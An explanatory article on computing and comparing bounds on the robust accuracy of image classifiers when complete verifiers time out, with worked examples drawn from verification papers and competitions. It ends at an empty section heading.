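# Reporting robust accuracy when complete verifiers time out

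## Robust accuracy, complete verifiers and why some runs do not finish in time

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that an image classifier labels correctly both in their original form and under every allowed small change. Researchers use it because a neural network can score well on ordinary test images and still fail on copies with changes that a person would hardly notice. An altered image that switches the network's answer from the right class to a wrong one is called an adversarial example or, in verification, a counterexample. Each image has far too many allowed variants to run through the network one at a time.

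Studies usually allow each pixel value to change by at most a perturbation radius ε, as long as the result is still a valid image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. All the values may change at once, and even a tiny photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class test set, has 3,072 of them (32 by 32 pixels in three colours).

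Write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $j$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The network is robust on $x$ if

$$f_y(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every } j \neq y \text{ and every valid } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

Let $r(x)$ be 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it fails. For a test set of $N$ images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n).$$

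An image's allowed variants include the unaltered image, so robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy. Papers use different names for robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call it adversarial accuracy and mostly report its complement, the adversarial error. An adversarial error of 48.98% is a robust accuracy of 51.02%.

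### What attacks and verifiers can establish

The way to test an image that takes the least computation is an attack, a heuristic search for a counterexample. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most hurts the correct class, bringing any pixel that has moved more than ε back within that limit. If the search finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust at the original image, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the image the search found. A failed search doesn't show that the network is robust there, because it may have missed a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD does very well when the nearest counterexample is close to the original image, and that its success rate drops sharply as that distance approaches ε.

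An incomplete verifier computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce under the allowed perturbations, though the region is usually larger than the true set of outputs. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the region, the network is proven robust to those perturbations. If a wrong class scores highest somewhere, there may be a real counterexample, or the region may just be too large. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that extra time does not help, because the method solves a loosened version of the problem.

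A complete verifier analyzes the exact set of outputs. Given enough time, it either proves each image robust or finds a counterexample, so it can compute robust accuracy exactly.

Tjeng and colleagues evaluated an MNIST digit classifier at the large radius of ε = 0.4. PGD found no counterexample for 60.78% of the test images. The best earlier incomplete method, by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, proved 37.51% robust, even though the network had been trained to make such proofs succeed. The complete verifier settled every image and found a robust accuracy of 51.02%, almost ten points below the PGD figure and more than thirteen above the incomplete verifier's. When nobody can compute the exact value, the attack provides an upper bound on robust accuracy and the incomplete verifier a lower bound.

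Complete verifiers often cannot decide every image, because studies give them a time limit per image, also called a timeout or cutoff. Each run ends with a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or neither, in which case the image is undecided. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual competition gave 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown".

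### How branch and bound works

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, a search method that *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) presented as a common framework for methods that had looked quite different. To test an image, the verifier looks for the minimum, over all allowed perturbations, of the margin by which the correct class beats its strongest rival. If the minimum is above zero, the image is robust. Any point with a negative margin is a counterexample.

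Finding the exact minimum margin directly is hard, so the verifier computes a lower bound on it that is quick to compute. A lower bound above zero proves robustness. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, discards those with bounds above zero, and keeps splitting the rest. It stops when no cases are left, which proves robustness, or when it finds a point with a negative margin. The bounds typically come from incomplete verifiers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes current practice as using branching around these verifiers to make the procedure complete.

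The verifier usually splits the problem at the network's ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and finding the minimum is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU units, $a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $b = \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$. The output is $-a - b$, and the task is to prove that it always stays above −5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 4, so bounding the two units separately gives a lower bound of −8 on the output, which is too low to prove this.

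We now split on the state of unit $a$. If $x_1 + x_2$ is positive or zero, $b$ is off and the output is $-(x_1 + x_2)$, which is at least −4. If $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, $a$ is off and the output is $x_1 + x_2$, which is also at least −4. Both lower bounds are above −5, so the property holds.

A tighter bound would have made the split unnecessary. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$. If we bound each ReLU from above by the straight line joining the two ends of its range, then $a \le (s+4)/2$ and $b \le (4-s)/2$. These upper bounds add up to 4 for every $s$, so the output cannot fall below −4. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but save splits later, and much of the engineering in a verifier concerns this trade-off.

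### Why run time explodes

Before the search, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit on each ReLU's input over all allowed perturbations of the image. If both limits are positive, the unit is always on, and if both are negative, it is always off. In either case the unit is stable and needs no split. If the limits have opposite signs, the unit is unstable, and the verifier may have to treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Each split can double the number of cases, so ten unstable units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 121 allow more than 10<sup>36</sup>. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this growth as a reason why a straightforward encoding for a general-purpose logic solver does not scale, since the solver may end up working through every combination.

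Exact verification means deciding whether some input within given limits drives the network's output into a given region. A search for a counterexample has this form. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in their proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem.

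Sälzer and Lange also traced the difficulty to finding the right on/off state for every ReLU. Given those states, a linear program quickly confirms that a suitable input exists, and with a bounded number of ReLUs the whole problem takes only polynomial time. The problem is hard even for networks with a single layer.

This describes the worst case, and most images are nowhere near it. In practice, run time depends on how many cases the bounds fail to eliminate, and that depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on a range of networks, and these four show that a network's size predicts little about run time. The wrong-classes column gives the average number, out of nine, that the verifier could rule out before the main search.

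| Network | ReLU units | Possibly unstable | Wrong classes ruled out | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, certified training, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| Same architecture, adversarial training, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| Single hidden layer, certified training, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 s |
| Residual network, certified training, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15.23 s |

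The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because they share the same architecture, data and radius. Certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove, left 121 units possibly unstable. Adversarial training, which trains the network on PGD counterexamples, left 546 possibly unstable, and its mean time was about 39 times as long. The 500-unit network took even longer because the verifier could not rule out any of its wrong classes in advance.

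The number of unstable units alone does not predict how long verification takes, since the residual network has by far the most of them and a short mean time. Early elimination of wrong classes partly explains this. The network's low ordinary accuracy, about 27%, may also contribute, because an image that it already gets wrong needs no search.

Run times vary just as widely between images on one network. On the adversarially trained network in the table, the median number of search steps (linear programs solved while branching) was zero, so the initial bounds sufficed for at least half of the images. The 90th percentile was 201 steps, the 99th was 20,195 and the maximum was 50,360. Tjeng and colleagues stopped each solve at 1,200 seconds, when 3% of this network's images were still undecided. Their step counts are therefore cut short, and the mean solve time of 135.74 seconds understates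 the average time needed to decide every image.

Newer software has the same long tail of slow runs. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports runs of the verifier Marabou on 500 MNIST problems for a network with six layers of 256 units. With one standard rule for choosing which unit to split, Marabou solved 248 of them in 86 seconds on average. The other 252 were still unsolved after 1,800 seconds.

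The order of the splits also matters, because a good split tightens the bounds in both halves, while a poor one leaves two problems that are still hard. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) measures this effect on networks that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The test used 100 CIFAR-10 images that a simple incomplete verifier could not prove robust and PGD could not break, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. On a small network with sine units, bounds without branching proved 4 images robust. Branching with a generic rule proved 9, and branching with a more precise estimate of each split's benefit and better-placed split points proved 60.

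### Why there has to be a limit

A test set of 10,000 images at up to 1,000 seconds each can take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine that handles one image at a time. Runs take much less time when most images finish early. Tjeng and colleagues needed roughly 10 hours on eight processor cores for the full MNIST test set on the easy network in the table. Each image is a separate problem, so using more machines also shortens the run. Without a time limit, a handful of images could delay the result indefinitely. Ladner and colleagues note that a single verification problem can take several days.

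They also describe a recent large run on six networks, with 10,000 images per network and a generous cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image. All six networks came from certified training, so they should have been comparatively easy to verify. Even so, between 1.32% and 14.33% of the images timed out, depending on the network, or 2,994 out of 60,000 in total. Those timeouts alone used nearly 35 days of computing without producing a verdict.

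Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the images. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can decide more of them if the user raises the limit. At any fixed limit, though, an incomplete verifier may decide some images that the complete one does not. On the 500-unit network, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier left about 16% of the test images undecided after 1,200 seconds each, and an incomplete verifier built for that kind of network had already proved 372 of those images robust.

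## Lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy

Suppose attacks and verifiers have run on a test set of $N$ images. A verifier has proved $R$ of them robust. The network misclassifies another $A$, either in their original form or under a known counterexample. The remaining $T$ are undecided, so $R + A + T = N$.

If the verdicts are correct, all $R$ proved images count towards robust accuracy and none of the $A$ images do. Some unknown number $K$ of the undecided images are robust as well, and all anyone knows about $K$ is that it lies between 0 and $T$. So

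$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{R+K}{N}, \qquad 0 \le K \le T,$$

and the two extreme values of $K$ give the bounds:

$$\frac{R}{N} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{R+T}{N} = 1 - \frac{A}{N}.$$

The lower bound on robust accuracy is verified accuracy. The upper bound is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which nobody has found a counterexample. The gap between them is $T/N$, where $T$ is the number of images left undecided because the verifier timed out and $N$ is the total number of test images.

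Only deciding more images can tighten these bounds, because the undecided images could all be robust or all be non-robust. Each new proof raises the lower bound by $1/N$, and each new counterexample lowers the upper bound by the same amount. On a test set of 10,000 images, $1/N$ is 0.01 percentage points, so if the bounds agree to two decimals as percentages, they are exactly equal.

Images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation still count in the denominator $N$. Suppose the network classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly and a verifier proves 520 of those robust. Verified accuracy is 520 out of 1,000, or 52%. Dividing by 850 instead gives 61.2%, which is the share of correctly classified images that the verifier proved robust.

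In papers that report adversarial error instead of robust accuracy, the roles are reversed, so proofs give an upper bound on the error, $1 - R/N$, and counterexamples give a lower bound, $A/N$. Papers also use similar names for opposite bounds on robust accuracy. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use "empirical adversarial accuracy" for the share of images that survive PGD, which is an upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that an incomplete verifier certifies, which is a lower bound.

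### Merging results image by image

Studies often use more than one tool, and the bounds are tightest when $R$ and $A$ combine the results of all of them. Suppose a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 images. An attack breaks 200 of the other 850. A verifier with a time limit proves 520 of the 850 robust and finds counterexamples for 180, of which the attack also broke 150.

| | Attack found a counterexample | Attack failed | Total |
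|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier proved the image robust | 0 | 520 | 520 |
| Verifier found a counterexample | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Verifier ran out of time | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 650 | 850 |

With the attack alone, $A = 150 + 200 = 350$ and the upper bound is 65%. With the verifier alone, $A = 150 + 180 = 330$ and the upper bound is 67%. Counting every image that either tool broke gives $A = 150 + 150 + 30 + 50 = 380$ and an upper bound of 62%. The lower bound is 52%, and the gap between the bounds comes from the 100 images that neither tool resolved.

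The column and row totals are not enough to calculate the 62% upper bound. Adding 150, 200 and 180 double-counts the images that both tools broke and gives an upper bound of 47%, which is impossible because it is below the lower bound. The smaller of the two separate upper bounds, 65%, is valid but looser than 62%. The totals show only that the two tools together broke at least 200 images, if the attack's list contains the verifier's whole list, and at most 330, the number of correctly classified images without a proof. The merged upper bound could therefore be anything from 52% to 65%.

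The zero in the table is a useful check because an image with both a proof and a counterexample would mean one of the tools is wrong.

If the verifier runs only on images that the attack failed to break, the two sets of results can be combined without checking for overlaps. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did this for one group of networks, running verifiers only on images that the network classified correctly and that a 200-step PGD attack had failed to break. In the example, the verifier would start with 650 images, break 30 and prove 520 robust.

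All the results must also come from the same images. Xiao and colleagues list a PGD accuracy of 50.61% and a verifier upper bound of 51.00% for one large CIFAR-10 network. They ran the verifier on only the first 1,000 test images. Each of those images counts for 0.1 percentage points, so the PGD accuracy of 50.61% must come from a different set and is not an upper bound for the 1,000 images.

Results at different radii can be counted together when the network and the images are the same. A proof at ε = 8/255 also holds at 2/255 because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. For the same reason, a counterexample at 2/255 is also a counterexample at 8/255.

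### The bounds of Tjeng and colleagues

Tjeng and colleagues give an early set of such bounds for eleven combinations of network and radius. Their table lists adversarial error. The version here converts it to robust accuracy and sorts the rows by the gap between the bounds. They tested each network on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

| Network and training | Test | PGD upper bound | Verifier upper bound | Verified accuracy | Gap (points) |
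|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 89.32% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 74.21% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% | 0 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 0 |
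| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.27% | 97.26% | 0.01 |
| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.88% | 75.81% | 0.07 |
| Residual, certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% | 0.31 |
| Small convolutional, certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% | 0.36 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% | 3.00 |
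| One hidden layer, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% | 16.45 |

In five cases the verifier decided every image, so the robust accuracy is exact. In four more, the lower and upper bounds differ by less than half a percentage point, which is small enough for most purposes. The adversarially trained convolutional network has a robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%, with 300 images undecided. The network with a single hidden layer of 500 units has a robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%, with 1,645 images undecided.

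On the 500-unit network, an earlier incomplete verifier by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had proofs for 372 of the images that the complete verifier left undecided. Adding these proofs lowers the upper bound on the error from 30.81% to 27.09%. The lower bound on robust accuracy rises from 69.19% to 72.91%, and the gap between the bounds shrinks from 16.45 to 12.73 percentage points. Adding the PGD results would not have narrowed the gap, because the complete verifier found a counterexample for every image that PGD successfully attacked.

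The earlier verifier certified 6,523 of the images (65.23%), and Tjeng and colleagues' verifier certified 6,919. Both verifiers certified only 6,151 of the same images, so together they cover 7,291, which is more than the larger total alone.

These figures come from 2017-era software running on eight processor cores, and a current verifier might well resolve many of the images left undecided.

### One figure, both bounds or a dash

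Many papers give only verified accuracy, which counts every undecided image as if it had a counterexample. Gowal and colleagues do this explicitly. They give a general-purpose optimizer ten minutes per image to solve the exact problem. If it runs out of time, they try a loosened version of the problem, and if that fails too, they count the image as attackable. They warn that this may overstate the error. For one small MNIST network, they report 3, 18 and 58 timeouts at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which overstate the error by at most 0.03, 0.18 and 0.58 percentage points.

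With so few timeouts, leaving out the upper bound loses almost no information. When there are many, verified accuracy can reflect the verifier more than the network. Wang and colleagues compared five verifiers on the same 1,000 MNIST images and the same network, which had eight layers of 100 units. The verified accuracies were 18.2%, 36.9%, 38.4%, 42.8% and 62.0%, although the true robust accuracy was the same each time.

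Wang and colleagues also report an upper bound from PGD. For the eight-layer network it is 82.0%, 20 points above the best verifier's 62.0%. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, their verified accuracy and the upper bound are both 24.8%, so that is its exact robust accuracy on those 1,000 images. From the verified accuracies alone, a reader could not tell that 24.8% is exact and that 62.0% may be up to 20 points too low.

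Xiao and colleagues report an even larger contrast on MNIST at ε = 0.1. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, their verifier proved 19% of the first 100 images robust, with a limit of one hour per image. They then trained a network with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and removed the very small weights that remained, which gave the verifier a smaller problem. It proved 89.13% of the full test set robust, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, from 95.04% to 95.38%. The different sets of images could explain a small part of the 70-point rise, but the rest must come from easier proofs or from a real change in robustness that PGD did not detect. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to faster verification.

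Gowal and colleagues also use a dash, for networks on which they could verify only trivial bounds in the time allowed. Their four larger-scale comparisons on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, converted from error to accuracy, show how much information a dash can omit. Two of the networks come from certified training, one using a method by Eric Wong and colleagues and the other using interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer, and trains the network to keep those limits tight.

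| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD upper bound | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.34% | 12.76% | – |
| Adversarial | 84.46% | 57.99% | – |
| Certified (Wong and colleagues) | 63.99% | 54.89% | 50.04% |
| Certified (IBP) | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |

The dash in the second row does not mean that the adversarially trained network has zero robust accuracy. It has the highest upper bound of the four, and its true value could be above those of both certified networks or far below them. For such rows, Gowal and colleagues advise readers to use the PGD error as a lower bound on the verified error, which in terms of accuracy means using the upper bound. That is sensible as long as nobody then compares the 57.99% in one row directly with the 50.02% in another, since they are different kinds of bound.

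Sometimes an attack can determine robust accuracy without a verifier. At 8/255, PGD found an adversarial example for every image that the standard network had classified correctly. The upper bound is therefore 0%, and the lower bound cannot be less, so Gowal and colleagues could report an exact result instead of a dash.

A missing upper bound is also a nuisance. The same comparison includes a result from Wong and colleagues' own paper with 53.89% verified accuracy at 2/255 but no PGD figure, so the only upper bound is the network's ordinary accuracy, 68.28%.

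### When bounds can rank two networks

Researchers mostly want these figures for comparing networks, and the usual comparison puts one verified accuracy next to another. That is a comparison of two lower bounds. Let network 1 have a lower bound $L_1$ and an upper bound $U_1$, and network 2 have $L_2$ and $U_2$. The difference in robust accuracy is largest when network 1 is at its upper bound and network 2 at its lower bound, and smallest in the opposite case:

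$$L_1 - U_2 \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}_1 - \text{robust accuracy}_2 \;\le\; U_1 - L_2.$$

Network 1 is certainly more robust than network 2 on the test set if $L_1 > U_2$. Equivalently, its lead in verified accuracy, $L_1 - L_2$, must be larger than network 2's gap, $U_2 - L_2$. Network 1's own gap does not matter, because resolving its undecided images can only increase its lead.

Testing both networks on the same images does not narrow the range of possible differences in their robust accuracy. A verdict on one network does not determine the verdict on the other, so an image that is undecided for both may be robust for network 1 and not for network 2, or the other way round. An image that is undecided for only one network could also turn out either way for that network. Adding up the most favourable case for network 1 on every image therefore gives $U_1 - L_2$ again, and adding up the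 least favourable gives $L_1 - U_2$. Shared images do reduce sampling error, the separate uncertainty that arises when a study tests only part of a test set.

Gowal and colleagues' two certified networks at 2/255 have bounds of 50.04–54.89% and 50.02–54.91%. Their lower bounds differ by 0.02 points, but the gap between each network's lower and upper bounds is almost 5, so the bounds don't show which network is more robust. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the same two training methods produced bounds of 73.08–73.84% for Wong and colleagues' method and 91.95–93.88% for IBP. The IBP network's lower bound is almost 19 points higher than the other's, far more than the other's gap of 0.76, so the IBP network is more robust.

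With more than two networks, the result is often a partial order. Wang and colleagues tested six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 on the same 200 images:

| Network (the original labels) | Verified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 41.5% | 53.0% |

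The bounds show which network has the higher robust accuracy in 5 of the 15 pairs. CNN-B-Adv-4 beats the bottom three networks, and CNN-A-Mix-4 beats CNN-A-Adv-4 and CNN-A-Adv. CNN-B-Adv, third by verified accuracy, cannot be ranked against any of the others because its 18.5-point range overlaps all of theirs. It may be the best of the six or nearly the worst.

The choice of verifier can even change how networks rank by verified accuracy. On the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Gowal and colleagues proved 44.12% of the images robust with interval bounds alone and 50.02% with the exact solver. At 8/255 the figures were 31.56% and 32.04%. They used the exact solver for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks because training against one verification method tends to make a network easy to verify with that method only. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports the same finding for incomplete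 verifiers and concludes that a single one gives an unreliable estimate of robust accuracy for robustly trained networks.

Kaulen and colleagues had too many training configurations to run a complete verifier on all of them, so they searched for good ones using verified accuracy from an incomplete verifier. They then ran complete verification on the configurations with the best trade-offs between ordinary and verified accuracy. The rank correlation between the two sets of verified accuracies averaged 0.76, where 1 means an identical order. Kaulen and colleagues consider this high, and it probably is for narrowing down a long list, but networks ranked close together could still swap places. They also note that the analysis covers only the shortlisted configurations.

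A complete verifier that times out has the same problem to a lesser degree. The fraction of inputs it verifies as robust is still only a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the gap between the two depends on how hard each network is to verify.

### A threefold rise in verified accuracy

Xiao and colleagues tried to make networks easier to verify, and their results show that verified accuracy can rise without a similar rise in robust accuracy. They trained networks in pairs. The control network had adversarial training, a penalty on large weights and some pruning, and the other network also had a training term that favors stable ReLUs. They used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, with 120 seconds per image.

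On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the hardest of their tests, the extra term cut the average number of unstable ReLUs from 665.9 to 54.2 and the average solve time from 82.91 to 22.33 seconds. Verified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

Each network has two upper bounds, one from PGD and one from the verifier's counterexamples. For the control network, PGD gives the tighter bound, 31.28% against the verifier's 33.46%, so the verifier must have run out of time on some images that PGD had successfully attacked. For the stability-trained network, the verifier gives the tighter bound, 22.74% against PGD's 26.78%. The best available bounds are therefore 7.09–31.28% for the control network and 20.27–22.74% for the stability-trained network.

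The stability-trained network's verified accuracy is 13.18 points higher, but the control network's lower and upper bounds are 24.19 points apart, so the change in robust accuracy could be anything from a loss of 11.01 points to a gain of 15.65. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement in verified accuracy mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish more proofs within the 120 seconds. It is unclear whether the network also became more robust. The drop in PGD accuracy is a reason to doubt it, but a weak one, because PGD missed many counterexamples on the stability-trained network.

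The records for individual images might settle which network has the higher robust accuracy. If the attack and the verifier broke entirely different images, merging their counterexamples would lower the control network's upper bound from 31.28% to 14.05%. Any upper bound below 20.27% would prove that stability training had helped. That would require PGD to have missed almost two-thirds of the images that the verifier broke, which is unlikely, but the published totals do not rule it out.

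The other four pairs have the same problem, with smaller numbers. The table uses the tighter of the two upper bounds in every case.

| Test | Control network | Stability-trained network | Possible change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% | −0.12 to +2.80 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% | −0.92 to +3.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% | −3.15 to +3.71 |
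| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% | −4.30 to +2.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% | −11.01 to +15.65 |

Stability training raised verified accuracy in all five tests, but the bounds don't prove that it raised robust accuracy in any of them. The closest case is MNIST at 0.1, where robust accuracy could have fallen by at most 0.12 points (12 of 10,000 images), and a few more counterexamples for the control network would be enough to prove an increase. Stability training also made the gap between the bounds much smaller in every test, so the robust accuracy of the networks trained this way is known to within 2.5 points.

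### Certified networks in 2026

Timeouts persist despite better verifiers and training methods. Ladner and colleagues describe a large verification run on six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The run supplied the 60 problems in a competition benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which were selected by difficulty, not at random. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which grew out of Wang and colleagues' method and won the 2026 competition.

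Ladner and colleagues report ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and the number of timeouts, but not the upper bounds in the last column. Those are the sum of certified accuracy and the share of timeouts, assuming that every run that did not time out ended in a proof or a counterexample.

| Test | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
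| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

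CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more units per layer. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the narrower network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide one's. This lead doesn't prove that the narrower network is more robust, because the wide network's upper bound is 14.33 points above its certified accuracy. The wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 12.34 points lower to 8.57 points higher than the narrower network's. Comparing upper bounds instead would favor the wide network, but wouldn't prove that it is more robust either.

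The other two pairs are closer, and the bounds do not rank them either. At 8/255, the narrower network's lower bound is 0.89 points higher, but the wide network's bounds are 1.32 points apart. On TinyImageNet, the wide network's lower bound is 0.54 points higher, but the narrower network's bounds are 2.36 points apart. More computing is most likely to settle the 8/255 pair, where only 132 images are undecided for the wide network. If the verifier found adversarial examples for 44 of them, the wide network's upper bound would fall below the narrower network's lower bound of 35.49%, proving that the narrower network has higher robust accuracy.

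The assumption behind the upper bounds does not affect this outcome. If some runs crashed or returned "unknown", their images would also be undecided. The upper bounds would then be higher than in the table, though no higher than the ordinary accuracy, and the ranges would overlap even more.

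## What the bounds assume about correct verdicts

The bounds on robust accuracy hold only if every proof and every counterexample is right. Suppose that $F$ of the $R$ proofs are false and that $G$ of the $A$ images counted as broken are in fact robust. If $K$ of the $T$ undecided images are robust, as before, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{R - F + G + K}{N}.$$

False proofs raise the reported lower bound, and invalid counterexamples lower the reported upper bound. The lower bound is wrong only if $F > G + K$, so robust images among the undecided ones can offset a few false proofs. When $T = 0$, there are no undecided images, so a single false proof makes the exact figure too high unless an invalid counterexample cancels it.

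A lower bound above the upper bound reveals an error, but many errors don't make the bounds cross. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 520 were proved robust, 380 were broken and 100 were undecided. If a new attack broke 60 of the 520 proved images, the upper bound would fall from 62% to 56%, still above the lower bound of 52%. The bounds cross only when images with contradictory verdicts outnumber the undecided ones. Comparing the tools' verdicts image by image reveals even a single contradiction.

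### Bugs in verifiers

In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou came first on a vision transformer benchmark by proving all 200 problems. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) notes that a soundness issue was found afterwards, due to Gurobi, the commercial optimizer that Marabou had used. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that the competition missed the issue because no participant had found a counterexample to any problem in that benchmark, which would have contradicted Marabou's result.

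Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on small networks with planted counterexamples, and three of the four produced false proofs. One bug involved average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. The auto_LiRPA library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so the bounds were wrong for networks where it doesn't. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely on this library. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, both tools reported all nine problems as verified when they split on the ReLUs. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

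### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 from left to right, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from neural networks. The activation function $x/(|x|+1)$ never decreases as $x$ grows in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

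Rounding in the verifier can produce a false proof about the ideal network. Even when the proof is correct, rounding in the program that runs the network can make it misclassify an image the proof covers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, stress that more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not fix the program's rounding. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and behave differently depending on it, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Their result matters most for networks from untrusted sources, since ordinary training is not designed to produce this behaviour.

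For an image very close to the decision boundary, $r(x)$ can be 1 for the ideal network and 0 for the program that runs it, so the two can have slightly different robust accuracies.

### Counterexamples to images that a verifier had proved robust

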